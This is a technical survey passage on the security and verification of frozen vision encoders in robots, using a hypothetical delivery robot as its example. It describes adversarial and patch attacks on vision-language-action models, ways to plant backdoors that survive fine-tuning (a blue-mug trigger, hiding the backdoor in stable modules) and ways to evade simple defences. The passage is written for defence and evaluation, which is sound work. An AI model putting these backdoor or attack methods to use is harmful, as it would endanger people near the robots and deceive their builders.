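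Both studies were entirely digital, and Pulfer and colleagues say that their alterations do not survive resizing or flipping, which limits their use in the real world. Both attacks also push features away from the right answer without controlling where they end up. On the delivery robot, such an attack might make the guard report a person in an empty corridor, and the robot would stop unnecessarily. To hide a person, an attacker would have to move the features close to those of an empty corridor. Pulfer and colleagues describe this targeted version but did not test it, so their near-zero accuracies show that an attacker can easily disrupt an encoder but do not show how precisely an attacker can control it.

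### Transfer between encoders

An attack transfers if a picture made to fool one model also fools another. Keeping the choice of encoder secret, or adding a second encoder as a check, helps a builder only if attacks do not transfer.

The two digital studies found little transfer. Silva and colleagues prepared pictures using one CLIP encoder and tested whether the pictures still retrieved the right caption. Retrieval failed for 99.1% of pictures with that encoder, but for only 6.4% with a CLIP encoder of a different design and 2.4% with ALBEF, another image–text model. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks transferred between some pairs of encoders but found no clear pattern. Transfer was more common between sizes of the same encoder family.

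Fine-tuning protects an encoder from attacks prepared on its public version only if it changes the network enough. Pulfer and colleagues prepared attacks with the public DINOv2 and tried them on adapted copies. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after LoRA (which trains small additions to the network) and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. A frozen or lightly adapted encoder is therefore exposed to anybody with the public file. But full fine-tuning protects an encoder only while the new weights stay secret, and it can also make a policy fail when surfaces or lighting change, as Jones and colleagues found.

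Low transfer in these studies does not prove that transfer is difficult for an attacker who aims for it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed a single visible patch to work across vision-language-action models. They first compared the visual features of two models on the same pictures, and a single linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variation. Suppose then that the second model's features are

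f₂(x) = f₁(x)A + e(x)

where A is a matrix and e(x) is what the map fails to explain. Subtracting the equation for the original picture from the one for the altered picture gives Δf₂ = Δf₁A + Δe, and so

‖Δf₂‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δf₁‖ − ‖Δe‖

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If that factor is not too small and the unexplained part changes little, a patch that greatly disturbs the first model must also disturb the second.

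Both conditions are hard to meet. The map leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and if the models share only some directions in their feature spaces, σ_min(A) could be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Experiments provide better evidence. Lu and colleagues report that their patch transferred consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. This may be partly because some of the models share a component. OpenVLA contains SigLIP, and π₀, another model they discuss, was built on PaliGemma, which also contains SigLIP.

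A second encoder on the delivery robot would thus give some protection against an attack prepared using the first, but much less against an attacker who knows about both and searches for a patch that disturbs both.

### Attacks on robot models

According to Li and colleagues, altered images affect a vision-language-action model mainly through its visual encoder. Whether the encoder's disturbed features lead to a harmful movement depends on the rest of the system, so tests on complete models are more informative for robotics than tests on encoders alone.

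In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that a robot model would stop issuing movements regardless of its instruction. Their attacker knows all the model's weights but cannot see or change the instruction. With changes limited to ε = 4/255, the attack worked on 95.4% of pictures for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π₀. Random noise of the same size worked on 8.3% of pictures for OpenVLA and never for the other two. On SpatialVLA, the attack's success rate rose from almost zero at ε = 1/255 to more than 95% at 8/255.

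The robot's instruction gives a little protection against hostile images, because features that stop the robot under one instruction may not stop it under another. A standard attack on OpenVLA, prepared with a single instruction, worked on 17.0% of pictures. When Wang and colleagues prepared pictures with 20 varied instructions, even a simple version of the attack worked on more than 90%.

An attack that stops the robot also tends to last longer than one that makes it move wrongly, because movement shifts the camera and can make the alteration stop working, while a stationary robot keeps receiving the same view. Standing still is usually the delivery robot's safest response to trouble, but the result depends on what the motors do when no new command arrives. If they hold the last speed, the robot keeps rolling at 2 m/s.

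*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch attack that needs only the encoder's weights and no details of the robot. Earlier patch attacks on OpenVLA also needed the language model's weights. In the LIBERO simulation, the new patch substantially increased the failure rate of several current models, and OpenVLA was the least resistant.

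| Study | What the attacker has | What changes | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | encoder | small changes to all pixels | digital pictures |
| Silva and colleagues | encoder | small changes to all pixels | digital pictures |
| Wang and colleagues | complete robot model | small changes to all pixels | digital changes to simulated views |
| Xu and colleagues | robot model's encoder | visible patch | simulation |
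| Lu and colleagues | one robot model, different from the target | visible patch | simulation and physical robots |

The attacks with the strongest evidence are also the hardest to carry out in a physical setting such as a corridor. The evidence shows that a serious attack on a frozen encoder in a physical robot is possible, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how often one would succeed against a moving robot in changing light.

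### Training an encoder to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on pictures altered to fool it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues applied it to CLIP's image encoder in *Robust CLIP* (2024). They started from the original encoder f and trained a new one, f_new, to minimise the average over training pictures of

max over x′ within the budget of ‖ f_new(x′) − f(x) ‖²

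For each picture, the training program searches for the alteration that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original ones, then adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. This needs no labels. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted choices of x′, so the loss also keeps the new encoder's features for ordinary pictures close to the old ones. Schlarmann and colleagues could therefore put the new encoder into existing vision-language models such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

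Every head benefits when altering an image moves the features less. For a linear head with weights w, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ times the distance the features move. Suppose the delivery robot's guard gives a person a score 2 points above its threshold, and ‖w‖ = 4. The features must move by at least 0.5 to hide that person. If the strongest alteration moves them by 0.3, the guard still works, although nobody trained it against attacks. Adversarial training reduces the movement for alterations that its own search finds, but unlike a certified bound, it does not prove that a better search would find nothing worse.

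*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, the method Schlarmann and colleagues used to train their encoder, causes large drops in CLIP's performance on unaltered images. It proposes training CLIP on altered images from the beginning instead, and reports that the resulting encoder keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability and that the extra robustness carries over to LLaVA. This is much more expensive, because it repeats the pre-training that most builders download an encoder to avoid.

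*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps the approach that needs less computing but changes the training material. It fine-tunes CLIP on altered web images with their captions, as in CLIP's original training, rather than on ImageNet categories. This worked better than earlier methods, but in a preliminary test with one standard size of CLIP, average accuracy over 14 datasets still fell from 56.1% on ordinary pictures to 33.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The attacker could change each colour value by only a single step (1/255), far less than the 4/255 and 8/255 allowed in the attacks above.

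Models that resist deliberate alterations do not seem to handle natural ones any better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on difficult natural variations in classification, segmentation and visual question answering, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. This is a serious drawback for a robot that encounters new carpets every year but may never encounter an attacker.

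Invented figures for the delivery robot show the size of the trade-off. Suppose the guard misses 0.1% of people with the ordinary encoder and 0.3% with the robust one, and an attack succeeds every time against the first and 40% of the time against the second. If a share q of encounters involve an attack, the two encoders miss equally many people when

0.001(1 − q) + q = 0.003(1 − q) + 0.4q

which gives q = 0.33%. The robust encoder is better only if an attack occurs in more than about one encounter in 300. Averages are a poor guide, however, if the builder's main worry is one determined attacker who can choose the time and place. The builder might then accept more ordinary errors, or keep the ordinary encoder and add a sensor that does not depend on it.

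Small changes spread over a whole picture and a conspicuous patch are different attacks, and training against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to patches by fine-tuning OpenVLA's encoder so that its features for a picture with a patch stayed close to the original features for the picture without one. They added a separate loss to preserve the features of ordinary pictures. This made OpenVLA more resistant to their own attack and to earlier patch attacks, though they tested the defence mainly on this one model and in simulation. The defence adds no delay when the robot is running because the encoder stays the same size. This matters in robotics because, as Li and colleagues warn, a protective step can take so long that a correct decision comes too late.

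Making an image encoder robust does not protect the text encoder. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore trained CLIP's text encoder against altered wording and combined it with robust image encoders. The delivery robot does not need this because its heads use no text, but a robot that takes typed instructions from strangers might.

### How a backdoor gets into an encoder

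An adversarial image exploits an unintended weakness, while a backdoor is a weakness that someone planted deliberately, with a trigger of their choice. The trigger can be an ordinary object, and using it requires no calculations or access to the robot.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. If a collection of image–caption pairs contains enough pictures in which a certain sticker appears with a caption about an empty corridor, the encoder can learn to associate the sticker with that phrase. An honest publisher may never notice. Silva and colleagues cite earlier research by Carlini and colleagues, which found that poisoning web-scale datasets is feasible. Checking datasets of this size by eye is impractical. At one second per picture, one person would need 317 years to view the 10 billion images behind SigLIP 2.

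The other way is to alter the weights. Someone who controls the file before publication can train the network further on ordinary examples with correct answers and trigger examples with answers the attacker has chosen. The altered network behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger.

Freezing an encoder preserves any backdoor in it. Suppose the backdoor's trigger makes the encoder's features for an occupied corridor nearly the same as those for an empty one. When the trigger appears, even a guard trained on clean pictures will report that nobody is there. The attacker doesn't need to know that the guard exists, and the builder can't remove the fault by improving the guard's training data.

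Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the fault either. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test with 100,000 pictures has less than a 10% chance of including it. If it does appear, the single failure will look like any other mistake.

### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

A backdoor can survive when a builder trains the downloaded model further on clean data, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inject Once Survive Later*. With their method, INFUSE, the attacker controls a robot model until it is published, has no influence on it afterwards, and never sees the user's training data.

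They first measured how much each part of a model changes when users adapt it. The visual encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head. They then hid a backdoor only in the parts that change little, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations, as a user would, and measured how often the robot completed its tasks. The success rates below are averages over the tasks in each setting.

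| Model and setting | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Published attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π₀.₅, LIBERO simulation | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulation | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA variant, physical robot arm | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The backdoor's location affected how well it survived clean fine-tuning. On OpenVLA, the attack score after fine-tuning was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts of the model, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that change most. An earlier method, BadVLA, scored 31.7%.

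The attack score needs careful reading, especially for the physical robot. It multiplies two ratios, one for how much the trigger reduces success and one for how well the model keeps its normal performance:

score = (1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) × (S_normal / C_normal)

S is the success rate of the backdoored model, and C is that of a clean model under the same conditions. When the physical arm had to knock over an object, the backdoored model succeeded in 8% of trials with the trigger and 44% without it. The clean model succeeded in 45% with the trigger and 46% without it. The score is (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%. A high score means that the robot fails at its task when the trigger is present, not that it makes a movement the attacker chose. Even the clean model failed in more than half of these trials.

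The simulated results are much clearer. They are worrying for frozen encoders because the encoder is one of the parts that keep the backdoor. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhou and colleagues used the encoder, projector and language model together and did not report a backdoor in the encoder alone. A fully frozen encoder changes even less than theirs did, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer.

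Simple defences did not work. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the attack score only to 87.5%, and adding noise reduced it to 91.5%. The encoder can still recognise a mug in a poor picture, and it can still recognise the trigger too. Restoring up to 20% of the model's modules left the score at 90.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users could look for modules that stay suspiciously unchanged during fine-tuning. That would not help the delivery robot's builder, who froze the encoder on purpose and so expects its modules to stay unchanged.

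### The limits of detection

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no general method can find every backdoor, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test D gives almost the same results on an honest model h and a backdoored model h̃:

| P(D(h) = 1) − P(D(h̃) = 1) | ≤ negl(n)

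"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security. The term negl(n) stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. A test that is not efficient, such as one that takes longer than the age of the universe, could still succeed.

Their first theorem covers a tester who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. It assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature hidden in its small details. The attacker can use a secret key to add a signature to any input with slight alterations, which changes the output. The tester cannot forge a signature, so has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two models differ. The theorem applies to any classifier, but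 someone inspecting the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second theorem holds even when the tester has the complete network and its training data, but it is much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a simple method that computes fixed random features and trains a linear classifier on them, and it assumes that a problem related to high-dimensional lattices is hard. A similar result covers a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. The attacker interferes only with the random choice of features, and the classifier is trained honestly. This setup closely resembles a frozen encoder with a linear head, but the theorem does not extend to an encoder trained on billions of pictures.

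The theorems show that testing cannot rule out every possible backdoor, and that access to the weights does not always help. They do not imply that a backdoor in a real encoder is undetectable. A builder who searches for backdoors and finds none has evidence against the kinds that the search can find.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a backdoor can sometimes be neutralised without being detected. The simplest case is a task whose correct answer g(x) is linear, so that g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, gives the model x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In the ideal case, each input looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, one such pair gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. If the user takes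 the majority answer from five independent pairs, that limit falls to about 0.008%.

This method needs no access to the weights and works even if the backdoor is undetectable. But it requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. Nobody knows of such a structure for deciding whether a picture contains a person. Adding random noise to a picture resembles this method but has no such guarantee, and it did little against the blue mug.

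### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With a modern hash function, changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A matching hash therefore shows that the builder has the file the hash was published for. If the file and the hash came from the same website, an attacker who took over the site could have replaced both. A digital signature reduces this risk because it also shows that someone with the publisher's secret key signed the file.

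A model inventory lists each module in a product, along with its version, source and hash, and ideally its training data and teacher models. The inventory is not evidence of a module's quality, but if researchers find a backdoor in one release of an encoder, a company with a good inventory can identify the affected robots that day. For a robot that uses C-RADIOv4, the inventory should also list DINOv3, one of C-RADIOv4's teacher models.

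| Problem | Would a hash or signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The download is damaged or incomplete | yes |
| Somebody replaced the file on a copy of the website | yes |
| A technician installed a different version | yes, if the builder recorded the right one |
| An attacker stole the publisher's signing key | no |
| An employee of the publisher altered the weights before signing | no |
| The training data contained poisoned pictures | no |
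| Somebody puts a hostile poster in the corridor | no |

INFUSE would pass these checks because the attacker controls the model before publication, so the poisoned file is the official one. The checks also cover only the files the builder includes. If an attacker changes the program that crops and resizes pictures, the encoder receives different inputs even though the weights' hash is still valid. The builder should therefore check the weights, the image-preparation code and its settings together each time the robot starts.

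Publishing the inventory lets an attacker learn which encoder to download, and publishing detailed test results carries a similar risk. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper by security researchers at Intel, notes that a list of a model's known weaknesses is an excellent guide for an attacker.

The same paper notes that developers often know little or nothing about how others made the models they use, and have no established way to quantify the risk they inherit. It recommends that they state and justify their security assumptions about each outside component. For the delivery robot, one assumption is that the file is the one the publisher released, which a signature can support well. Another is that nobody planted a trigger that hides people from the model. To support that assumption, the builder may have little more than the publisher's reputation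 and a search that found nothing.

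## Testing and verifying the module by itself

A matching hash confirms which file is installed, but not how well the module works. Statistical testing runs the module on a sample of pictures and estimates how often it fails. Formal verification proves that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the delivery robot's guard misses a person with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or worse, the builder chooses n so that a guard this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

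(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore requires about 30,000 independent encounters in which the guard misses nobody.

At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet that meets 50,000 people a day would miss about five of them daily. Most misses would not end in a collision, because people step aside. For evidence that the whole fleet would miss fewer than one person a year, the builder would need to test about 55 million encounters. A single test robot that met 500 people a day would take 300 years to do that.

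If the module misses once, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one miss in 30,000 encounters supports only a rate below about 1 in 6,300. The builder could plan from the start for a longer test that allows one miss, which needs about 47,000 encounters to meet the original target. The builder cannot validly retrain the head on the missed picture and continue the count, because the earlier successes came from the old head.

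The 95% also applies only to one planned test of one guard. If a builder tests 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

At ten frames per second, the robot's camera produces 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, so an afternoon's recording can look like a very large test when it isn't one.

Consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same lamp, and a frozen network gives nearly the same output for nearly the same picture. If each encounter lasts five seconds, 30,000 frames contain only 600 encounters. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

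n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within an encounter are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.9, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 665 independent ones. A recording without a miss then supports a miss rate below about 1 in 220, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would support if all the frames were independent.

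It is better to count encounters and define failure by the danger. The robot needs 2 metres to stop from full speed, so an encounter could count as a miss if the guard has not reported the person before they come within 2 metres plus a margin for computing time. A first detection at 1 metre would then be a failure, but a single bad frame at 10 metres would not.

Even encounters may not be independent. If the same 40 employees walk past all month, the test samples their clothes and ways of walking, and gives little information about how the module would handle a visitor in a wheelchair.

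### Sampling the operational domain

The zero-failure rule applies only to the kind of encounters in the sample. In a NASA report on aviation, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe an operational design domain by parameters that span the conditions a system is designed for. They ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. For the delivery robot, the parameters might include lighting, floor colour, distance, clothing, posture and dirt on the lens.

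A purely random sample of normal use can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in unlit corridors, where the guard misses 1 person in 200, and it misses nobody elsewhere. The overall miss rate is 1 in 20,000, which beats the builder's target, but the people who clean the building at night would bear all the risk. A test with 30,000 random encounters would include about 300 in the dark, and the guard would have a 22% chance of passing it without a miss.

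The builder can test each condition separately and weight the results by how often that condition occurs in service. If a share wᵢ of encounters happens in condition i, with miss rate pᵢ, the overall miss rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ. This gives a fair average and still shows the rate for each condition. But supporting a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in unlit corridors still takes 30,000 encounters there, and a random sample would need about 3 million encounters to include that many.

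Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since ten parameters with four values each have over a million combinations. Testing every pair of values from different parameters is realistic, because there are only 720 such pairs and one test scene can cover 45 of them. Pairwise testing would reveal that the module does badly on dark coats in dim light, but it might miss a failure that occurs only when the floor is also wet.

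The builder also has to test the version of the software that will be deployed. Agogino and colleagues ask for evidence of performance during development, after training is complete, and again after developers convert the model into the program that will run in the aircraft. The conversion matters for a robot too, because if the on-board computer stores weights with less precision than the developer's machine, the features differ slightly, and the earlier tests were of a slightly different function.

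Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence a component of a given criticality needs. The zero-failure rule doesn't determine this either, because someone still has to choose p.

### Test pictures the encoder may have seen

Test pictures taken from public benchmarks may already be in an encoder's training data, because many benchmark pictures are on the internet, where developers of large encoders also collect training data. If so, the encoder's features may suit those pictures unusually well, even if it was trained without labels, as DINO was.

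Suppose an encoder saw 20% of a benchmark's pictures in training, and a head on it misses 2% of people in those pictures and 10% in the rest. The benchmark would show a miss rate of 8.4%, but the robot would miss 10% of people in operation. A builder could remove the overlapping pictures, but that requires a list of the training images, which is not public for SigLIP or DINOv2.

Selection has a similar effect even when the training and test images don't overlap. Developers choose training methods, and builders choose encoders, partly by their scores on a few well-known benchmarks, so some of the winner's advantage will be due to luck on those particular images.

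Pictures taken after the publisher released a frozen encoder cannot have influenced its weights, and a hash proves that the file has not changed since. New photographs from the robot's own corridors are therefore clean test data for the encoder. The builder still has to keep them separate from the pictures used to train the heads, and should split the collection by person and day. Splitting by frame can put almost identical frames from the same encounter in both the training and test sets.

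### Searching for failures

Random sampling estimates how often failures occur, but it finds the worst ones slowly. An attack that follows the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels finds them much faster, though a failed attack is weak evidence that no failure exists.

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence published at a leading security conference. It had 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When he ran the defence's own attack code on part of the data, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. The original evaluation had used a faulty attack that searched in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

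Carlini recommends thinking about attackers even when the concern is accidental failure, because a failure that a determined attacker cannot cause is unlikely to happen by chance. It is hard to know that an attacker cannot cause a failure, but formal verification tries to prove this for a limited set of inputs.

### Carrying bounds through a network

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in the set. The simplest method replaces each input value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network.

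Suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.2 and 0.4. The smallest value of 2a − b comes from the smallest a and the largest b, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The largest comes from the largest a and the smallest b, which gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Both are positive, so the maximum with 0 changes nothing and h lies in [0.4, 1.0]. An output h − 0.3 then lies in [0.1, 0.7], so it is positive for all of the infinitely many allowed pairs of a and b. For a whole layer, the program does the same for each neuron. To find the lower bound, it uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and it reverses these choices for the upper bound.

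Interval bounds are quick to compute but often too wide. We can add a second neuron, g = max(0, a), which lies in [0.4, 0.6], and make the output y = h − g + 0.1. Intervals give a minimum of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so they cannot prove that y is positive. But that minimum is impossible, because h would need a = 0.4 while g would need a = 0.6. The actual output is y = (2a − b) − a + 0.1 = a − b + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final interval can be too wide to prove anything.

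Tighter methods keep the formula for each neuron's value instead of only its minimum and maximum. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in recent competitions, bounds each neuron above and below by straight lines, then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the output's bound depends only on the input. If a neuron is certainly active or inactive, the line is exact, as in the example above.

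The harder case is a neuron whose input x can be negative or positive. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is y = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.2. The line αx lies on or below max(0, x) for any α from 0 to 1, so

y ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.2

With α = 0 or α = 1, this guarantees only that y ≥ −0.3. With α = 0.5, it proves that y ≥ 0.2. The "α" part of the verifier uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the best bound. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so a poor search can miss a proof but cannot produce a false one.

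If this is not enough, the program splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and the neuron is exactly linear in each. The "β" part includes these extra conditions in the bounds efficiently. The program discards cases once it has proved them and keeps splitting the rest, which is called branch and bound. Thirty neurons that all need splitting can produce over a billion cases. Much of the research therefore aims to prove large groups of cases together. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. Its developers describe a further method, which removes parts of the search already settled, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They report that it can more than halve the running time for proofs about the stability of a learned controller.

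### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives all verifiers the same problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. It settled 3,164 of that track's 3,373 problems, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points.

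The high score does not mean that the field is close to finished, because the best tool on each group of problems gets 100 points however many it solves. The results for individual groups are more informative:

| Problems | Weights in the network | Input numbers that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
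| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance in generated road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Simple image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

These results are from α,β-CROWN. They do not measure how often such networks are reliable, because the competitors selected the problems. For example, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 problems removed pictures that a basic method could already verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier without branch and bound, proved none of the remaining problems.

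A large network can be easier to verify than a smaller one if few of its inputs vary. The networks for generated road pictures have up to 68 million weights but only five input numbers that vary, so a program can divide the input range into small pieces. It can't do that with the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture. The competition also includes VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights that takes pictures of this size, but some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel.

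Some of the networks for generated road pictures contain a vision transformer, the design of most current encoders, but only those five input numbers vary. A separate set of problems tests two vision transformers when every colour value of a picture can change by one step out of 255. These networks have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, while the smallest DINOv3 has 21 million, about 300 times as many. One type of layer was also replaced to make verification easier. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

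Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves it will still classify correctly after any allowed change. One CIFAR-10 network has 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to two steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the network of the same basic design has only 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy, which is too low for a useful guard on the delivery robot, even with a proof.

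Verifying even these small networks takes a lot of computing. Out of 60,000 problems, 2,994 remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, and more than twice as many unsettled problems. Some of the drop in certified accuracy may therefore come from the verifier's time limit and not from the network.

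### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded no incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is much harder to detect. Some problems therefore have answers known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set from 2025 in which every problem had a hidden counterexample, so any claim of proof probably meant a bug.

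Many verifiers analyze a module as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round after each operation, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side depending on the software and processor. The 2026 competition rules specify the software used to check counterexamples. This makes the competition reproducible, but a robot's own computer may still give a different result. A builder should require some margin, for example a score at least 0.01 above the threshold, and show that rounding errors are smaller than that margin. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

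### Verifying only the head

If the encoder is too large to verify, a builder can still verify its small head. In one of the competition's text problems, a pre-trained language network turns each sentence into features, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides whether the sentence belongs to a safety-critical category, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting features, and tested whether verifiers could prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

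The proof covers infinitely many feature lists and takes seconds, but it leaves out the pre-trained network. A new rewording could produce features outside the box, which the proof does not cover.

The delivery robot's guard has the same gap. Its linear head hardly needs a verifier, because a limit on how far the features move also limits how much the score changes. It is harder to prove that the features stay within that limit under a dimmer lamp or with a different coat, which requires bounds on the encoder.

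### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. Colour values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each is normally distributed with standard deviation s.

Let pA be the probability of the most common label under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ be the cumulative standard normal distribution and q its inverse. If an attacker moves the picture by a total distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the probability of the top label cannot fall below Φ(q(pA) − d/s). The runner-up's cannot rise above Φ(q(pB) + d/s). These limits hold for every possible classifier, and a classifier that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary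 reaches them. The top label is therefore certain to stay ahead while

q(pA) − d/s > q(pB) + d/s

Solving for d gives the certified radius

R = (s/2)(q(pA) − q(pB))

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a change of total size R spread evenly over them changes each value by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

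The certificate covers little even when the change is confined to one place. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. This is outside the radius, so the certificate does not cover that change or a larger one, such as adding a poster to the wall.

The builder has to estimate pA from noisy copies. The zero-failure rule applies again, and this time the tests are independent because a computer draws the noise. Showing with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99 requires about 300 copies that all get the same label. At ten frames per second, the robot would have to run its encoder about 3,000 times a second.

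Noise with s = 0.5 also hides most of the detail in a picture. A frozen encoder that was not trained on noisy pictures may give poor features for them, and then no label reaches 99%. Less noise harms the features less, but with s = 0.1 the radius falls to 0.23. Unlike exact verifiers, smoothing works in principle for encoders of any size, but the guarantee applies only to the slow, noisy version of the guard.

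### The specification problem

Even a perfect verifier can only prove a precise statement. Engineers can write one for the collision-advice networks because the five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and a rule can refer directly to those quantities. The delivery robot's builder would like to prove that the guard outputs "yes" for every picture that contains a person, but nobody has a formal definition of which grids of 150,528 numbers contain a person, and a program that could decide this correctly would itself be the perfect guard.

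Some of the difficulty is in defining what counts as a person, rather than in the mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether a reflection in a glass door counts, and whether a hand visible around the edge of a doorway does.

Researchers therefore usually prove a narrower claim, that the module gives a picture the same label after any small change to its pixels. This proof extends a human's label for one picture to nearly identical pictures. It does not cover another picture of the same person taken a moment later. If the guard misses somebody in the original picture, the proof would show only that it also misses them after small changes to the pixels.

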